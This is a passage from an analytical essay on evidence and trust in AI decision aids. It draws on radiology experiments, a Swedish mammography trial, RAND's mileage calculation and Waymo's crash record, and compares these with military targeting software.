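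Distrust doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Before they started, the radiologists read about the program's measured performance and saw 50 examples of its output. Only 16% said in the closing survey that they thought it was inaccurate, yet the radiologists still gave it too little weight. This suggests that an officer could believe a good test report on the launcher software and still use its labels badly.

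The proposed remedy is to stop showing every prediction to every doctor. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists behaved, it would be best to let either the program or an unaided radiologist decide most cases. If the radiologists had correctly combined the program's predictions with their own judgment, it would have been best to give many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

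The experiment is an imperfect guide to hospitals. The patients had already been treated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone, although paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. The panel's opinion may be wrong in places. The radiologists never found out which of their answers were right. With months of feedback, they might have learned when to follow the program.

### A screening trial where AI helped

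AI did improve results in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned each woman to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, and the radiologists could see the scores.

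Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. A higher detection rate is not always good for patients, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. Results published in early 2026 partly answer that worry, because cancers that appeared between screenings, which include ones that screening missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76).

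The most likely reason for the difference is that the software in Sweden also determined how many radiologists read each image. Images it scored as low risk got one reading, and those it scored as highest risk got two. If one radiologist gave the score too little weight, a colleague still read the most suspicious images. In the chest X-ray experiment, the program only gave a number to the one person making the decision.

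The tasks also differed. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the women had cancer, so the software could be confident about most images, and the chest program also helped when its predictions were confident. Neither study varied only the division of work, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. An army could test it with launcher software by showing one group of analysts every label and, for a second group, using the software only to choose which images two analysts would examine.

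### The 275 million miles

For driverless cars, the obvious comparison is with human drivers, and the obvious test is to drive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to go. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in one mile, a fleet completes n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one, that probability must be no more than 5% when F is the human rate:

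(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation uses the same zero-failure formula that gave 299 trials for launcher software, but applies it to a much rarer failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred in that time, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

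Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving alone before selling them, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulation and other methods. They recommended pilot programmes and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

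### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. It publishes its crash rates, whoever was at fault, beside estimates for human drivers in the same five urban areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
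|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

The human rates are less certain. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars still had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company also adjusted the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

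Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparing new cars full of sensors with everything people drive, including old cars, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That objection would matter more to someone choosing between a Waymo and a new car with automatic emergency braking than to a pedestrian, who could be hit by any car on the road. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

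The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read federal reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication.

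With only 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' choice of which crashes to keep matters more, because if they should have kept twice as many, the reduction would be only 36%. The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where there was little data. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, very close to the company's own figure.

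The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. The cars used no freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and they often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Having no one in the car makes that trip safer, but it gives little evidence of how safe a passenger would be.

Together, the two sets of results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This evidence doesn't extend to other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage, or to snow-covered country roads.

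The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. At least one person has died, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and with three deaths it would be about 2.9. Both limits are above the national rate of 1.09, so the mileage alone isn't enough to show that the cars kill fewer people.

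The national rate is also an awkward benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, and it counts a death in a two-car crash once, though both cars were involved. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from cars that have so few serious crashes, but this means inferring the rate of fatal crashes from the rate of other crashes. A car could have an excellent record of avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a software fault that very rarely sends it through a red light at full speed.

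If the cars really have an 80% lower death rate than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. By then it would be running different software than it did for the first hundred million miles.

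### Whether the record changes minds

AAA, the American motoring association, asks drivers each year about fully self-driving vehicles. In early 2025, 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one, and 13% said they would trust one. The share who were afraid had been 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Fear was more common in 2025 than in 2022, although Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles in the meantime with few serious crashes.

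The AAA survey is weak evidence that safety data fail to persuade people. Most respondents had probably never seen the data, and AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, including those from companies with worse records. The survey also came before the independent results of 2026. Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association of state highway safety offices, offers another explanation in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He thinks people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Someone who applies that standard will be swayed more by one bad crash than by a thousand avoided ones, like the people who abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

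Infobae reports that officials in some large cities are reluctant to admit Waymo because of blocked traffic and the loss of driving jobs. A lower crash rate doesn't address either concern.

J.D. Power, a consumer research company, has found that people who have ridden in driverless cars are far more confident in the technology than people who have not. Part of this gap must exist because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them. That alone could produce a gap even if riding changed nobody's mind. To measure the effect of a ride, researchers would have to offer free rides to some participants chosen at random and survey all participants before and after.

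If riding builds trust, it does so with very little evidence. At the human crash rate in the table, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of an injury crash, compared with about 1 in 300,000 at Waymo's rate. A passenger who arrives safely has learned almost nothing about which rate applies, just as the Air Force secretary learned little about weapons decisions from an hour in an AI-controlled fighter. Passengers do learn whether the car brakes smoothly and gives way to cyclists, and they may judge it on that basis.

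In this case the data happen to support riders' trust, but a smooth ride in a much more dangerous car would probably have reassured them too.

### How combat differs

| | Medical AI | Driverless cars | AI in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people use it | Daily | Over 4 million miles a week for Waymo | Little in peacetime, heavily in war |
| Whether errors come to light | Sometimes, through biopsies or later illness | Nearly always, if there is a crash | Often not |
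| Whether anyone publishes results | Trials in journals, reports of serious harm | Crashes by law, mileage by choice | Very little |
| Whether someone is trying to defeat it | Rarely | Occasionally | Constantly |
| Who bears the harm | Patients, who may also benefit | Passengers and other road users | Soldiers, and civilians who had no say |

Frequent use lets an operator notice a bad update quickly. At its current rate, Waymo should have about three injury crashes a week. If new software tripled that rate, the company would probably notice within two weeks. An army at peace gets no comparable results, because nobody is seriously trying to hide launchers from it.

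A war can produce many uses of a system, as the campaign against Iran did, without showing whether the system was right each time. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and recordings, and a patient whose cancer was missed will usually come back. After an artillery strike in a wood that the enemy holds, there may be nobody who can go and check what was hit.

Publication is the easiest of the five for a government to change. Federal rules make Waymo report even minor contact, which Infobae says came to 797 crashes in six months. That number means little without the miles driven, which outsiders know only because the company chooses to publish them. The strike totals for Iran also mean little on their own. The Pentagon could release how many of the software's recommendations officers accepted, and how many a later check found to be wrong, without revealing the targets' locations. An enemy might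 learn something from a detailed breakdown by terrain or camouflage, so some secrecy is justified.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. This caused a traffic jam, but the protesters had little to gain by making the car crash. A military enemy has every reason to look for the most damaging failure and to hold it back until it matters most. Even 271 million miles of safe driving among people who mostly wanted the cars to avoid them would be poor evidence of how a system would perform against such an enemy.

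The people at risk from medical AI and driverless cars can also refuse them, at least to some extent. A nervous passenger can call an ordinary taxi, a patient can ask for a second opinion, and a city can try to keep the cars off its streets. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to collect evidence and show it to people. A family driving past a missile battery can't choose whether the battery's officer uses launcher software, and can't see the software's test results. Their distrust of inadequate software won't harm the army or the vendor, so any pressure to test it has to come from commanders, lawmakers and allies.
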